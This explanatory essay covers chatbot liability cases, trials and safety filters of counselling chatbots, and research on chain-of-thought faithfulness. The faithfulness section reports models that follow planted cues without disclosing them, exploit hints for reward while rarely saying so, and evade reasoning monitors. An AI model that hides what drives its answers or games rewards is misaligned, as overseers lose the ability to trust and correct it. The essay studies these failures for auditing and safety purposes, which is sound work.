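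Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers. The court accepted that outsiders could not follow how the chatbot reached an answer, but held that this made no difference because Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and could influence what it said. After the complaint, the company had an instruction added to the model's prompt and a filter that suppressed the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), which the judges took as proof of that influence. They added that even under a test of reasonable care, the company should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. They left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

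A filter that removes the word "Facharzt" from every reply also removes it from correct answers about other doctors at the clinic. The website had advertised several who did hold specialist titles, some of whom have since left. The filter must also cover inflected forms, since the false answers contained the plural "Fachärzte", which a search for "Facharzt" would miss.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

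Another German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. These summaries are not support chatbots, but the defence was similar. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check the information for themselves. The judges noted that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if users had to verify every source (Tech Newsday, *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*). Google said this ruling was not final either.

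Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. It also says that someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and that the business should correct problems quickly. Companies that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

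A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, according to DLA Piper, which had found no American decision comparable to *Moffatt* as of June 2026. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found none in South Africa. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and binds no court in the United States, South Africa or England. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English judges will reason in much the same way, but lists unsettled questions, including how often a company must test a chatbot and whether a disclaimer would help. Companies therefore have good reason to assume that they will be held responsible for their chatbots, but less guidance on how much checking would count as reasonable care.

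### The fare question with a policy lookup

Suppose Air Canada had kept its approved answers in a table. Each entry would contain a topic, the situation it applies to, the answer's text, the policy it is based on, the approver's name, and the approval date. A learned classifier would assign the customer's message to a topic and a situation. Ordinary code would then find the matching entry and display its text unchanged.

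Moffatt's question would have matched the entry for bereavement fares before travel, and the reply might have been "Please request the reduced fare before you fly. We cannot accept requests after travel is complete." The reply could not have included the 90-day rule unless someone had put it in the table. A question to Cursor about using two devices would have matched no entry, so the program would have forwarded the email to an employee. The log would have recorded the source, rule and approver for the reply to Moffatt, and the lack of an approved answer for the email to Cursor.

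This guarantee holds only if the program displays the text unchanged, but many support systems give the retrieved text to a language model, which then writes the answer. Aesthetify said its chatbot had worked from the company's own website texts and FAQs, and that these contained nothing false about the two doctors. The consumer association did not concede this, but if it is true, the chatbot gave three false answers about the doctors' qualifications despite working from accurate documents. Flow engines use written rules to choose the next step, and policy checkers test a model's proposed action or answer. Both are meant to allow freer wording with less risk of such errors.

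A lookup also doesn't check whether an approved text is still correct. If the airline had once accepted late requests and someone had later changed the web page but not the table, customers would have received the old rule, along with its approver's name. This may have happened to Moffatt, though nothing in the decision confirms it. The airline could reduce the risk by having the page and the chatbot draw on the same entry. A company can at least trace who received an outdated entry, because the log lists them. *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, points out that a company may have to find out whether an error affected other customers. With a generative model, each of those customers may have received a differently worded mistake.

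The classifier can also misclassify the question. A customer might write, "I flew to my gran's funeral last week, how do I get the bereavement rate?" If the classifier detects the topic but not the past tense, the program may display instructions for booking a reduced fare, and the customer will reasonably conclude that she qualifies. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 3% of questions and 2% of the correctly classified ones match an outdated entry. The share of customers who get the right answer is then 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%. Even with no invented rules, about 490 of 10,000 customers would get a wrong or unsuitable answer.

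A Toronto car dealership's chatbot, Quinn, made a similar error with real data. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that Quinn offered a customer $27,162.79 for his BMW, exactly what he still owed on it, and that the dealership said Quinn had confused the loan payout with the purchase price. The figure was the correct loan balance, so looking it up again would not have exposed the mistake. According to The Autopian, Quinn also answered a counteroffer of $28,000 with "sounds reasonable". A rule in program code that only an employee can confirm a price would have stopped both replies. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC asked about the case, so no court had to decide whether it was binding.

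Finally, a customer may receive the right text and still not know how it applies. Moffatt asked for the reduced rate on November 17, after the outbound flight but one day before the return flight. Whether travel was "complete" depends on whether the two one-way tickets count as one trip. Rivers did not need to decide that question, because the chatbot's reply had allowed late requests. A lookup would have displayed the sentence about completed travel, but an employee would still have had to decide whether it applied to the return flight.

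## Counsellors that generate every reply: prompted models and Therabot

A table of approved answers suits an airline, whose customers ask about a limited number of rules, but counselling clients describe problems that no author has listed. Some developers therefore let a large language model write all of the counsellor's replies. They can steer the model with written instructions (prompting) or with further training on example conversations (fine-tuning). Both methods impose soft constraints, meaning that the model can still depart from them. Researchers at Brown University followed a group of prompt writers for 18 months, and a team at Dartmouth College tested a fine-tuned chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial.

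### Prompted counsellors in the Brown study

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which seven peer counsellors from an online support platform wrote prompts to make language models act as counsellors. The seven had training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which clients learn to notice and question thoughts that keep them distressed. Between May 2023 and October 2024, they tried their prompts on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two Claude 3 models. They played the client in 110 sessions and revised the prompts as they went. The sessions stayed private, and the researchers analysed 60 of the counsellors' group discussions about what had gone wrong.

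Three licensed psychologists, who had no part in writing the prompts, then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers took public transcripts of conversations between real clients and human peer counsellors, stopped after a client's message and had a model write the next reply. This protected clients from the model, but the psychologists could not see how the client would have reacted to each reply.

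The researchers sorted all the comments under 41 codes and merged these into 15 risks.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of adaptation to the client | Rigid use of one method; dismissal of the client's experience |
| Poor collaboration | Long, one-sided replies; ready-made solutions; agreement with harmful beliefs; blaming clients for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
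| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Dependence on users to notice errors; poor responses to crises; failure to refer clients elsewhere; abandonment of distressed clients |

In one simulated session, a client said she felt her father wished she had not been born and that she was a burden. The model answered that this was "quite a heavy burden for you to bear yourself". All three psychologists thought the reply strengthened a belief that a CBT therapist would have helped her question. They may be right, but a counsellor trained in reflective listening could open with much the same sentence and then question the belief in her next turn, which a test of single replies does not include.

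In a clearer example, a client wrote at 3:30 in the morning about feeling lonely and said it was "too depressing". The model apologised, said it could not provide the help the client needed and recommended a professional or a trusted person, but gave no phone number. The client had been talking about rejection, and one psychologist called the reply a further rejection.

The group's earlier paper, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), describes the opposite mistake, in which models kept counselling clients who had disclosed substance use or self-harm. Prompting the model to refer clients sooner will probably produce more replies like the one at 3:30, while prompting it to stay with the client will produce more counselling of people it should have referred. If the crisis is detected, a script can avoid this choice with a fixed message that gives a crisis number and keeps the conversation open until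 a person takes over.

The models were not flexible either, even though they had no script. They repeatedly labelled quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT category, and one psychologist complained that they gave rote definitions from self-help books. A clinic that uses such a counsellor can no longer approve each sentence, and it gets little of the responsiveness that was supposed to justify losing that control.

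Some of the faults may lie outside the models. One peer counsellor reported that messages about a female perpetrator often triggered a terms-of-service warning, while a similar message about a man did not. Iftikhar and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the platform's moderation was responsible. If it was the moderation, a hard constraint meant to protect users was interrupting some of them as they described abuse.

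### Why the Brown study gives no rate of harm

The headline of Brown University's press release, *New study* (2025), says that chatbots "systematically violate" ethics standards. The study does not count how many replies or sessions contain violations, so it cannot show whether most do. It also does not break the risks down by model or apply the same 15 categories to human counsellors. The three psychologists all worked in one country, no patients took part, and developers have since replaced every model in the list with newer ones. The researchers studied only prompted models, reasoning that most people who use a public model for therapy prompt it, and they leave open whether fine-tuned models have the same faults.

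Some of the categories are also more informative about generated text than others. The psychologists regarded any empathetic self-reference by a program as deceptive, so a rule-based chatbot would commit the same violation whenever it displayed a scripted "I'm sorry to hear that." Abandonment and agreement with a harmful belief depend much more on what the client has just said, so they are better evidence of how difficult it is to steer a model with instructions.

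The study is therefore most useful as a list of failures to test for. People with counselling training still met these failures, even with more than a year to improve their prompts. Measuring how often they occur requires a fixed set of situations and a definition of a violation. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) describes such a benchmark, MindEth-Bench, which turns provisions from Chinese mental-health law and professional codes into scenarios with observable boundaries. American psychologists would also recognise principles such as equal treatment and the prevention of harm, but a model that passes under one country's code could still fail under another's.

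### How the Dartmouth team built and supervised Therabot

Therabot took far more work to build than a prompted model. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, said in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (Tomasi, 2025) that more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on it in five and a half years. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Therabot as a combination of two open models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, that the team fine-tuned on expert-curated CBT transcripts.

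The team used a technique called quantised low-rank adaptation. Much of a network consists of large matrices of learned numbers. The technique leaves each original matrix W as it is, stored at reduced precision to save memory, and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the program adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then has to set 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The addition makes tokens typical of the transcripts more probable in every conversation, so the model sounds more like a therapist without an instruction to do so in its prompt. If no therapist in the transcripts gives medical advice, the model also gives it less often, though training can't rule it out.

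The team also prompted the model to use evidence-based strategies and the conversation history, and used a separate classifier to screen messages for signs of a crisis. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies during the trial and intervened when one was inappropriate.

### The trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. They randomly assigned 106 participants to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

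The Therabot group improved more than the waiting-list group in all three conditions. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions among users of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages describe change within the group that used Therabot. People on waiting lists often improve somewhat as well, because they tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, so the effect of the chatbot is smaller than the percentages suggest. (They also can't be set beside the fifth of a standard deviation in Tessa's trial, which was a difference between groups.)

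Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental-health professional. The researchers who ran the trial count this bond as a success. The psychologists in the Brown study would probably count part of it as deceptive empathy, since users trusted the program partly because it wrote as if it understood them. Symptom scores can't settle that disagreement, because a false impression may well help a client get better.

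Clinicians had to correct Therabot 13 times, for instance when it had given medical advice. If each correction concerned a different person, 12% of users received a reply that staff considered inappropriate enough to correct. The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care* quotes Jacobson as saying that users spent an average of about six hours each with the chatbot. That makes about 636 hours in total, or one correction for every 49 hours of use. Since the supervisors' job was to correct replies, they apparently acted after the user had seen them. The number of corrections is also a poor measure of faults such as rigid advice or excessive agreement, which a clinician might notice without interrupting.

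### The case against scripts

Therabot is the strongest evidence that a chatbot can help counselling clients without a script. It generates its own sentences and follows no fixed order of questions. Users in its trial had clinical-level symptoms, and some were at high risk of eating disorders, the group for which psychologists had designed Tessa's script. They improved, and used the program for hours.

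The waiting-list control weakens this argument, because Therabot's users also received daily reminders and a reason to expect improvement, which may account for part of the benefit. This objection applies equally to the evidence for scripts, since Tessa's trial also used a waiting list.

The effect of human supervision is harder to discount, because the trial tested the chatbot together with clinicians who read and corrected its replies. The researchers also excluded the people in most danger. A company that released the same model to the public without the clinicians or the screening would be offering something that nobody had tested. Heinz told reporters, "Patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back", and Dartmouth repeats the researchers' caution that generative chatbots can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

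Therabot's results give good reason to doubt that clients need a script to benefit. The Dartmouth team still found that its replies needed checking, so clinicians reviewed every sentence after the model wrote it, whereas a psychologist approves a script's sentences in advance. Each additional client adds to the clinicians' work, but a script needs approval only once, however many people use it. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson argues for Therabot on the grounds that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If providers must read every reply, Therabot will relieve that shortage less than its results suggest.

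### Whether scripted or generative chatbots work better

In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) pooled nine studies of rule-based chatbots and six of LLM-based ones, including Therabot. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Positive values favour the chatbot, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

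| Symptoms | Rule-based: g (95% interval) | LLM-based: g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant. Both estimates for LLM-based chatbots are higher, but their intervals are wide because there are so few studies, so the lack of significance does not show that language models are ineffective. With three studies, the calculation has at most two degrees of freedom, so an estimate must lie more than four standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with about two in a large sample. When Du and colleagues compared the two types directly, the estimates favoured LLM-based chatbots by 0.10 for depression and 0.53 for anxiety, but neither difference was significant.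 The data are compatible with a clear advantage for language models and, for depression, also with a clear advantage for rules.

The studies in the two columns also differed in what they tested and what they compared it with. Two of the LLM studies tested chatbots that informed patients before an operation, which is quite different from counselling. Three compared the chatbot's effect on anxiety with that of human staff, while the studies of rule-based chatbots mostly compared them with self-help books or no treatment. The rule-based chatbots reduced depression more than no treatment did, but not significantly more than a book.

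Even the division into two types is uncertain. Emohaa, a Chinese support chatbot, is among the rule-based programs in this analysis but among the generative ones in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review. A hybrid system can reasonably be classified as either, and with so few studies, reclassifying one program could change the pooled result.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, reviewed trials with university students and declined to make causal claims about architecture. In their data, the type of chatbot was confounded with the year, the country, the therapeutic method and the comparison group. Confounding means that two possible causes vary together, so the data can't show which of them produced a difference. Their pooled result for depression shows how bad the problem is. It rests on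 three trials:

| Chatbot | Architecture | Country | Year of publication | Length of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISHA | Rule-based | Switzerland | 2024 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| Unified Protocol chatbot | Hybrid | Japan | 2025 | 8 weeks |
| KAI | Generative | Israel | 2026 | 12 weeks |

If KAI's users had improved most, the cause could have been the language model, the longer treatment or something about Israeli students that year. Larger samples of the same kind would not separate these explanations, because each architecture would still be tested in a different country and with a different length of treatment.

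Together, the three chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with waiting lists (95% interval 0.27 to 0.56). The reduction in anxiety was similar, at 0.44 across four trials. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. They also pooled two trials that compared MYLO, a rule-based problem-solving program, with ELIZA, a chatbot design from 1966 that imitates a therapist by simple rules, and found no reliable advantage for MYLO on depression or anxiety. The intervals are too wide to show that the two programs are equally good, but the result supports the suspicion that much of a chatbot's advantage over a waiting list comes from having something to talk to.

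One large trial, of the chatbot KAI, included a better comparison than a waiting list. Researchers assigned 995 distressed students to KAI, a waiting list or face-to-face group therapy. The group therapy comparison can show whether a generative chatbot adds anything to existing human help, but not what a script would have achieved. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign similar clients to scripted and generated versions of the same program. The makers of Woebot ran a small trial of this kind, and another group has compared an unscripted model with scripted ones.

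### Which safety mechanisms developers report

Olisaeloka and colleagues' scoping review covers 21 studies of generative mental-health chatbots from 11 countries. It maps what the studies report without pooling their results. The most common technical safeguards were fine-tuning, which twelve teams used, and prompt engineering, which nine reported, sometimes in combination.

Fewer teams put other components around the model. One assistant used a separate program to recognise high-risk topics. When the program found one, the assistant bypassed ChatGPT and displayed a prewritten message with crisis lines. This is a hard constraint only if the program recognises the topic. For another chatbot, Clare, the developers deliberately made the filter flag too many messages and had people review those it flagged. A third system, TeaBot, withheld its answer when its classifier's confidence was too low.

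HopeBot shows that a prompt alone may accomplish little. Its developers used GPT-3.5 to conduct a standard depression questionnaire, and their prompt fixed the order of the questions and the scoring. When testers sent simulated suicidal messages, HopeBot gave general reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care. The prompt covered how to run the questionnaire, but the program needs to abandon the questionnaire when a client is in danger.

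The reviewers found much less protection once a chatbot was in use. Most studies reported no human monitoring, and several had no detailed protocol for a crisis. Only two, the trials of Therabot and Woebot, described a formal process for recording adverse events, and no study defined the term. The absence of reported harm in the other 19 is therefore weak evidence of safety. A team that reads every reply will find more bad ones than a team that reads none, so its chatbot will look worse in the published results.

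This also limits what the review can show about which safeguards work. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that layered designs appeared to outperform simpler ones, which is plausible because a second component can catch errors that the first misses. But the studies used different tests and seldom looked for failures in the same way. Many commercial systems are missing from the review because their makers have not published the designs.

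The reviewers doubt that reading every message is practical outside a trial, and suggest using classifiers to select conversations for human review. This would save a great deal of labour, but staff would see only the failures in conversations that the classifier selected. Therabot's classifier searched for crisis language and could easily have missed calmly worded medical advice. Staff found such replies because they were reading every message.

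### Average benefit and the single reply

A good average result in a trial does not imply control over each reply. If a chatbot helps 100 people a good deal but gives the next person advice that puts her in hospital, the average will hardly change.

A trial of Therabot's size also provides little evidence about rare events. If an event has probability p for each user, the chance that it happens to none of n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So even if none of the 106 Therabot users had received a catastrophic reply, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 3/106, or about one user in 35. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 users with no cases.

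*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of another fine-tuned chatbot, Ash, reports both kinds of measurement. It followed 305 adults and found that symptoms of depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations at the ten-week follow-up. Two of its four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The study had no control group and included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the figure probably overstates Ash's effect. The researchers classed nearly half of the participants as non-responders.

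The same researchers tested individual replies. They gave the model ten prompts that described situations such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts, and generated 100 answers to each. Before any filtering, 87.7% of the answers passed and 123 failed. The researchers say this pass rate is within the range reported for human therapists. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower. But the overall pass rate does not show how well the model handled each situation. The model could have failed all 100 times on one prompt and still scored 87.7%.

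Ash had a two-stage filter, a fast classifier followed by a language model that could block and replace a message. It flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed all of these users to appropriate help. The clinicians also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crises that the filter had missed and found none. By the same calculation as before, the filter could still have missed crises in up to 3/1,200 (0.25%) of sessions, or about 19 in the whole study. Hull and colleagues had also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts before the study began, so this was an easier test of the filter than use by the general public would be.

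## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its replies

Clinicians who read every reply, as Therabot's supervisors did, can correct a bad one without knowing its cause. To prevent the next one, they need to know the cause, and the easiest way to look for it is to ask the model. Suppose the clinic's chatbot runs on a language model and doesn't ask about symptoms during a session with a patient who has stopped taking her tablets. A supervisor types "Why did you skip that question?", and the model answers that the patient had already said she felt fine.

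When a model cites a patient's remark as its reason for skipping a question, that reason may be a rationalisation even if the patient did make the remark, since the model composed the explanation after the session. A supervisor could test it by rerunning the conversation, say 20 times with the remark and 20 times without it. If the model skips the question 18 times with the remark and 17 times without it, the remark explains very little of the model's behaviour.

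Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is better evidence of why a model gave its reply than an explanation it gives when asked afterward, because the model composes the reply with the trace in its context. Most research on stated reasons has therefore tested the trace.

### Planting a cause

Researchers don't know all the causes of a reply, so they add one themselves. They give a model a multiple-choice question and then repeat it with a cue that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

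disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses cues that suggest an answer to the model. One reads "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." Others hide the answer in fake metadata or in code that appears to grade the response. A fourth tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer and may decide whether to use it.

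Reasoning that mentions the cue may still misdescribe the cue's role in the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) words its cues as clinical context, such as a colleague's opinion or a patient's belief, and scores the reasoning more strictly. It separates cases in which the cue led the model to its answer from cases in which the model mentioned the cue only at the end, to check an answer it had already reached on clinical grounds.

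Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased their prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the correct options in the worked examples in a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their explanations did not mention the bias.

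Researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on models that had learned to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They added six types of hint to questions from two academic benchmarks, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and information obtained without permission. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of a complete one. Rewarding models for correct answers during training raised the rate at which they mentioned hints only modestly before it levelled off. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit hints for reward during training, but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

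### Newer models and the visible answer

Both of those models are now old. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the same six types of hint and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Low disclosure is therefore not inherent to reasoning models, but an operator has to measure the rate for the model in use.

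The rate also depends on who or what judges whether a trace mentions a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three automatic classifiers gave rates between 69.7% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of ten percentage points between two studies may therefore come entirely from how they scored the traces.

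Clients see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which one of the 12 models had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest disclosure rate in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases here, the keywords appeared in the reasoning and not in the answer. The keyword search counts words such as "source" and "pattern", which a model may use for other reasons, especially in a long trace, so the gap between trace and answer may be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

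### Misleading cues in medical questions

In a clinic, misleading cues can arise by accident, as when a doctor's wrong diagnosis is copied from one set of notes to the next until it looks like confirmed history. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They then checked whether the visible responses to a subset of 1,153 questions mentioned the added sentence.

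| Model | Chose the wrong option: evidence / assertion | Response omitted the cue: evidence / assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% / 73% | 10% / 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% / 62% | 54% / 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% / 49% | 52% / 87% |

Bare assertions misled all three models more often than fabricated evidence did, and the models' responses mentioned the assertions less often. A cue that a response omits may not have changed the answer. Most responses that omitted fabricated evidence had not adopted the wrong answer, but 61% to 88% of those that omitted an assertion had. An assertion attributed to an authority shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 points for one attributed to the patient.

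The two open models mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of their traces. A supervisor who can read the traces is therefore much better able to spot its influence than one who can't, but GPT-5.4's provider withholds them, as frontier providers generally do. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured the difference by using a small model to detect signs of outside influence. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean answers, it detected 78% of the misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces and at most 32% from any model's visible responses.

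The 78% detection rate is probably optimistic, because the researchers had told the monitor what to look for after studying the same data. Without that guidance, it caught 46%. Even at 78%, a clinic would get many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 decisions were misled, the monitor would flag 78 of them and 495 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. The test also used only single multiple-choice questions, whereas a cue in a counselling session has more opportunities to influence what follows.

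### Reading the steps

Some traces are influenced by the cue but never mention it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the smallest model, cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to the question without the cue and let the model finish 30 times. Because the cue was gone, any remaining pull towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. When the cue had been fabricated evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% once about a third of the trace was included. When it had been an assertion, this took nearly three quarters of the trace, though some of that delay may reflect how late the model commits to any answer. A clinician reading one of these traces would see an argument for the wrong answer but no sign that the cue had prompted it.

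Nor can readers easily tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by its "advantage":

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V is the chance that the model reaches its eventual answer from s, and Q is that chance after it adds a. The researchers estimated both by letting the model finish 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the trace contained two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

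For the smallest model tested, only about 2% of the steps changed the chance by more than ten points. Other language models, asked to pick out those steps from the text, did better than random guessing but fell far short of the best accuracy possible given the measurement noise. Specially trained models did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on those that ended in a right one. This is mildly encouraging for someone who investigates errors, although the wrong traces were easier partly because the decisive step was often just the statement of the answer. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so the 2% figure may not hold for counselling.

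OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and calls for auditing methods that do not rely on that reasoning alone.

### Looking at activations

One such method is to examine the model's activations, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to each token. The list h in the formula for raw scores is an example. Researchers collect activations from many conversations, label each with a property of interest and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise it:

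p(property) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training the probe fits w and b and leaves the model unchanged. The probe doesn't depend on the model's own account, so it can reveal something the written reasoning leaves out. In a 2026 study that Young cites, Boppana and colleagues used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that no longer affects it. At the clinic, a probe might show that the model had settled on closing the session before it wrote anything about how the patient felt, in which case the remark about feeling fine would be a rationalisation.

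But a probe only shows that the activations contain the information, and the model may not have used it. To test whether it did, researchers can change the activations and see whether the reply changes. For instance, they can add a multiple of a "steering vector" v, so that h becomes h + αv. This resembles the supervisor's experiment with the deleted remark, except that the change is inside the network.

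Even after a successful intervention, the supervisor would not know why the model skipped the question. Someone has to suspect a cause and collect examples of it before training a probe, and the real cause may be one that nobody suspected. A reply of 40 tokens also involves 40 choices, each influenced by many things at once, while the experiment measures one influence at a time. A clinic that rents its model has no access to the activations. For now, the method is more useful to developers who study how a model tends to behave than to an auditor investigating a single complaint.

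### Systems built from readable steps

Mattias Wahde and Marco Virgolin would avoid the problem by not letting a neural network make the decision. In *The five Is* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2021), they object that explanations of neural networks come after the fact and case by case, so they don't help anyone foresee the next failure. They propose five principles for systems that people can inspect from the start. Wahde had already designed a dialogue manager, DAISY, that followed two of them, interpretability and independent data. *DAISY* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2023) describes an extended version that follows all five.

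| Principle | Requirement | DAISY's version |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each step of a decision | Decisions consist of operations such as search, sort and compare |
| Inherent capability to explain | The program can describe its steps in plain language | Each operation includes a description of itself |
| Independent data | Facts are separate from conversational abilities | An owner can replace one restaurant's data with another's |
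| Interactive learning | A person can teach the program through conversation | The teacher dictates the steps, using certain key phrases |
| Inquisitiveness | The program proposes extensions, and a person approves them | After a lesson about France, it asks whether the steps apply to other countries |

When asked for the largest city in France, DAISY finds all the cities in its data, keeps those in France, sorts them by population in descending order, takes the first and reads its name. If the user wants an explanation, the program combines the descriptions of these five operations. The explanation is faithful because it lists the operations that produced the answer. An investigator could test this by changing the sort order, which would produce a different city. She could apply the same test to the strategy labels or the traces of beliefs and goals that some hybrid systems produce.

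Wahde and Virgolin compared DAISY with two neural systems, DF-Net and GPT-3, on requests to an in-car assistant and requests for tourist information. Precision is the share of facts in a system's answers that belonged there, and recall is the share of required facts that its answers contained. The small sets had 45 requests each, all similar to those DAISY had learned.

| Test set | DAISY: precision / recall | GPT-3: precision / recall | DF-Net: precision / recall |
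|---|---|---|---|
| Car, small | 100% / 81.5% | 85.3% / 73.3% | 51.6% / 60.7% |
| Tourism, small | 100% / 75.0% | 97.2% / 85.8% | 37.3% / 41.7% |
| Car, full | 92.3% / 32.1% | not tested | 68.3% / 57.6% |
| Tourism, full | 86.5% / 20.5% | not tested | 29.6% / 42.2% |

The perfect precision on the small sets follows from their construction, as Wahde and Virgolin acknowledge, because DAISY could not retrieve a wrong fact there. The full sets are more informative. Of 1,000 facts that users of the car assistant needed, DAISY would supply 321 and add about 27 wrong ones, while DF-Net would supply 576 and add about 267. (The last recall figure for DAISY is doubtful. The paper also prints 20.5% as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and both can't be right. If 20.5% is the F1, recall is about 12%.)

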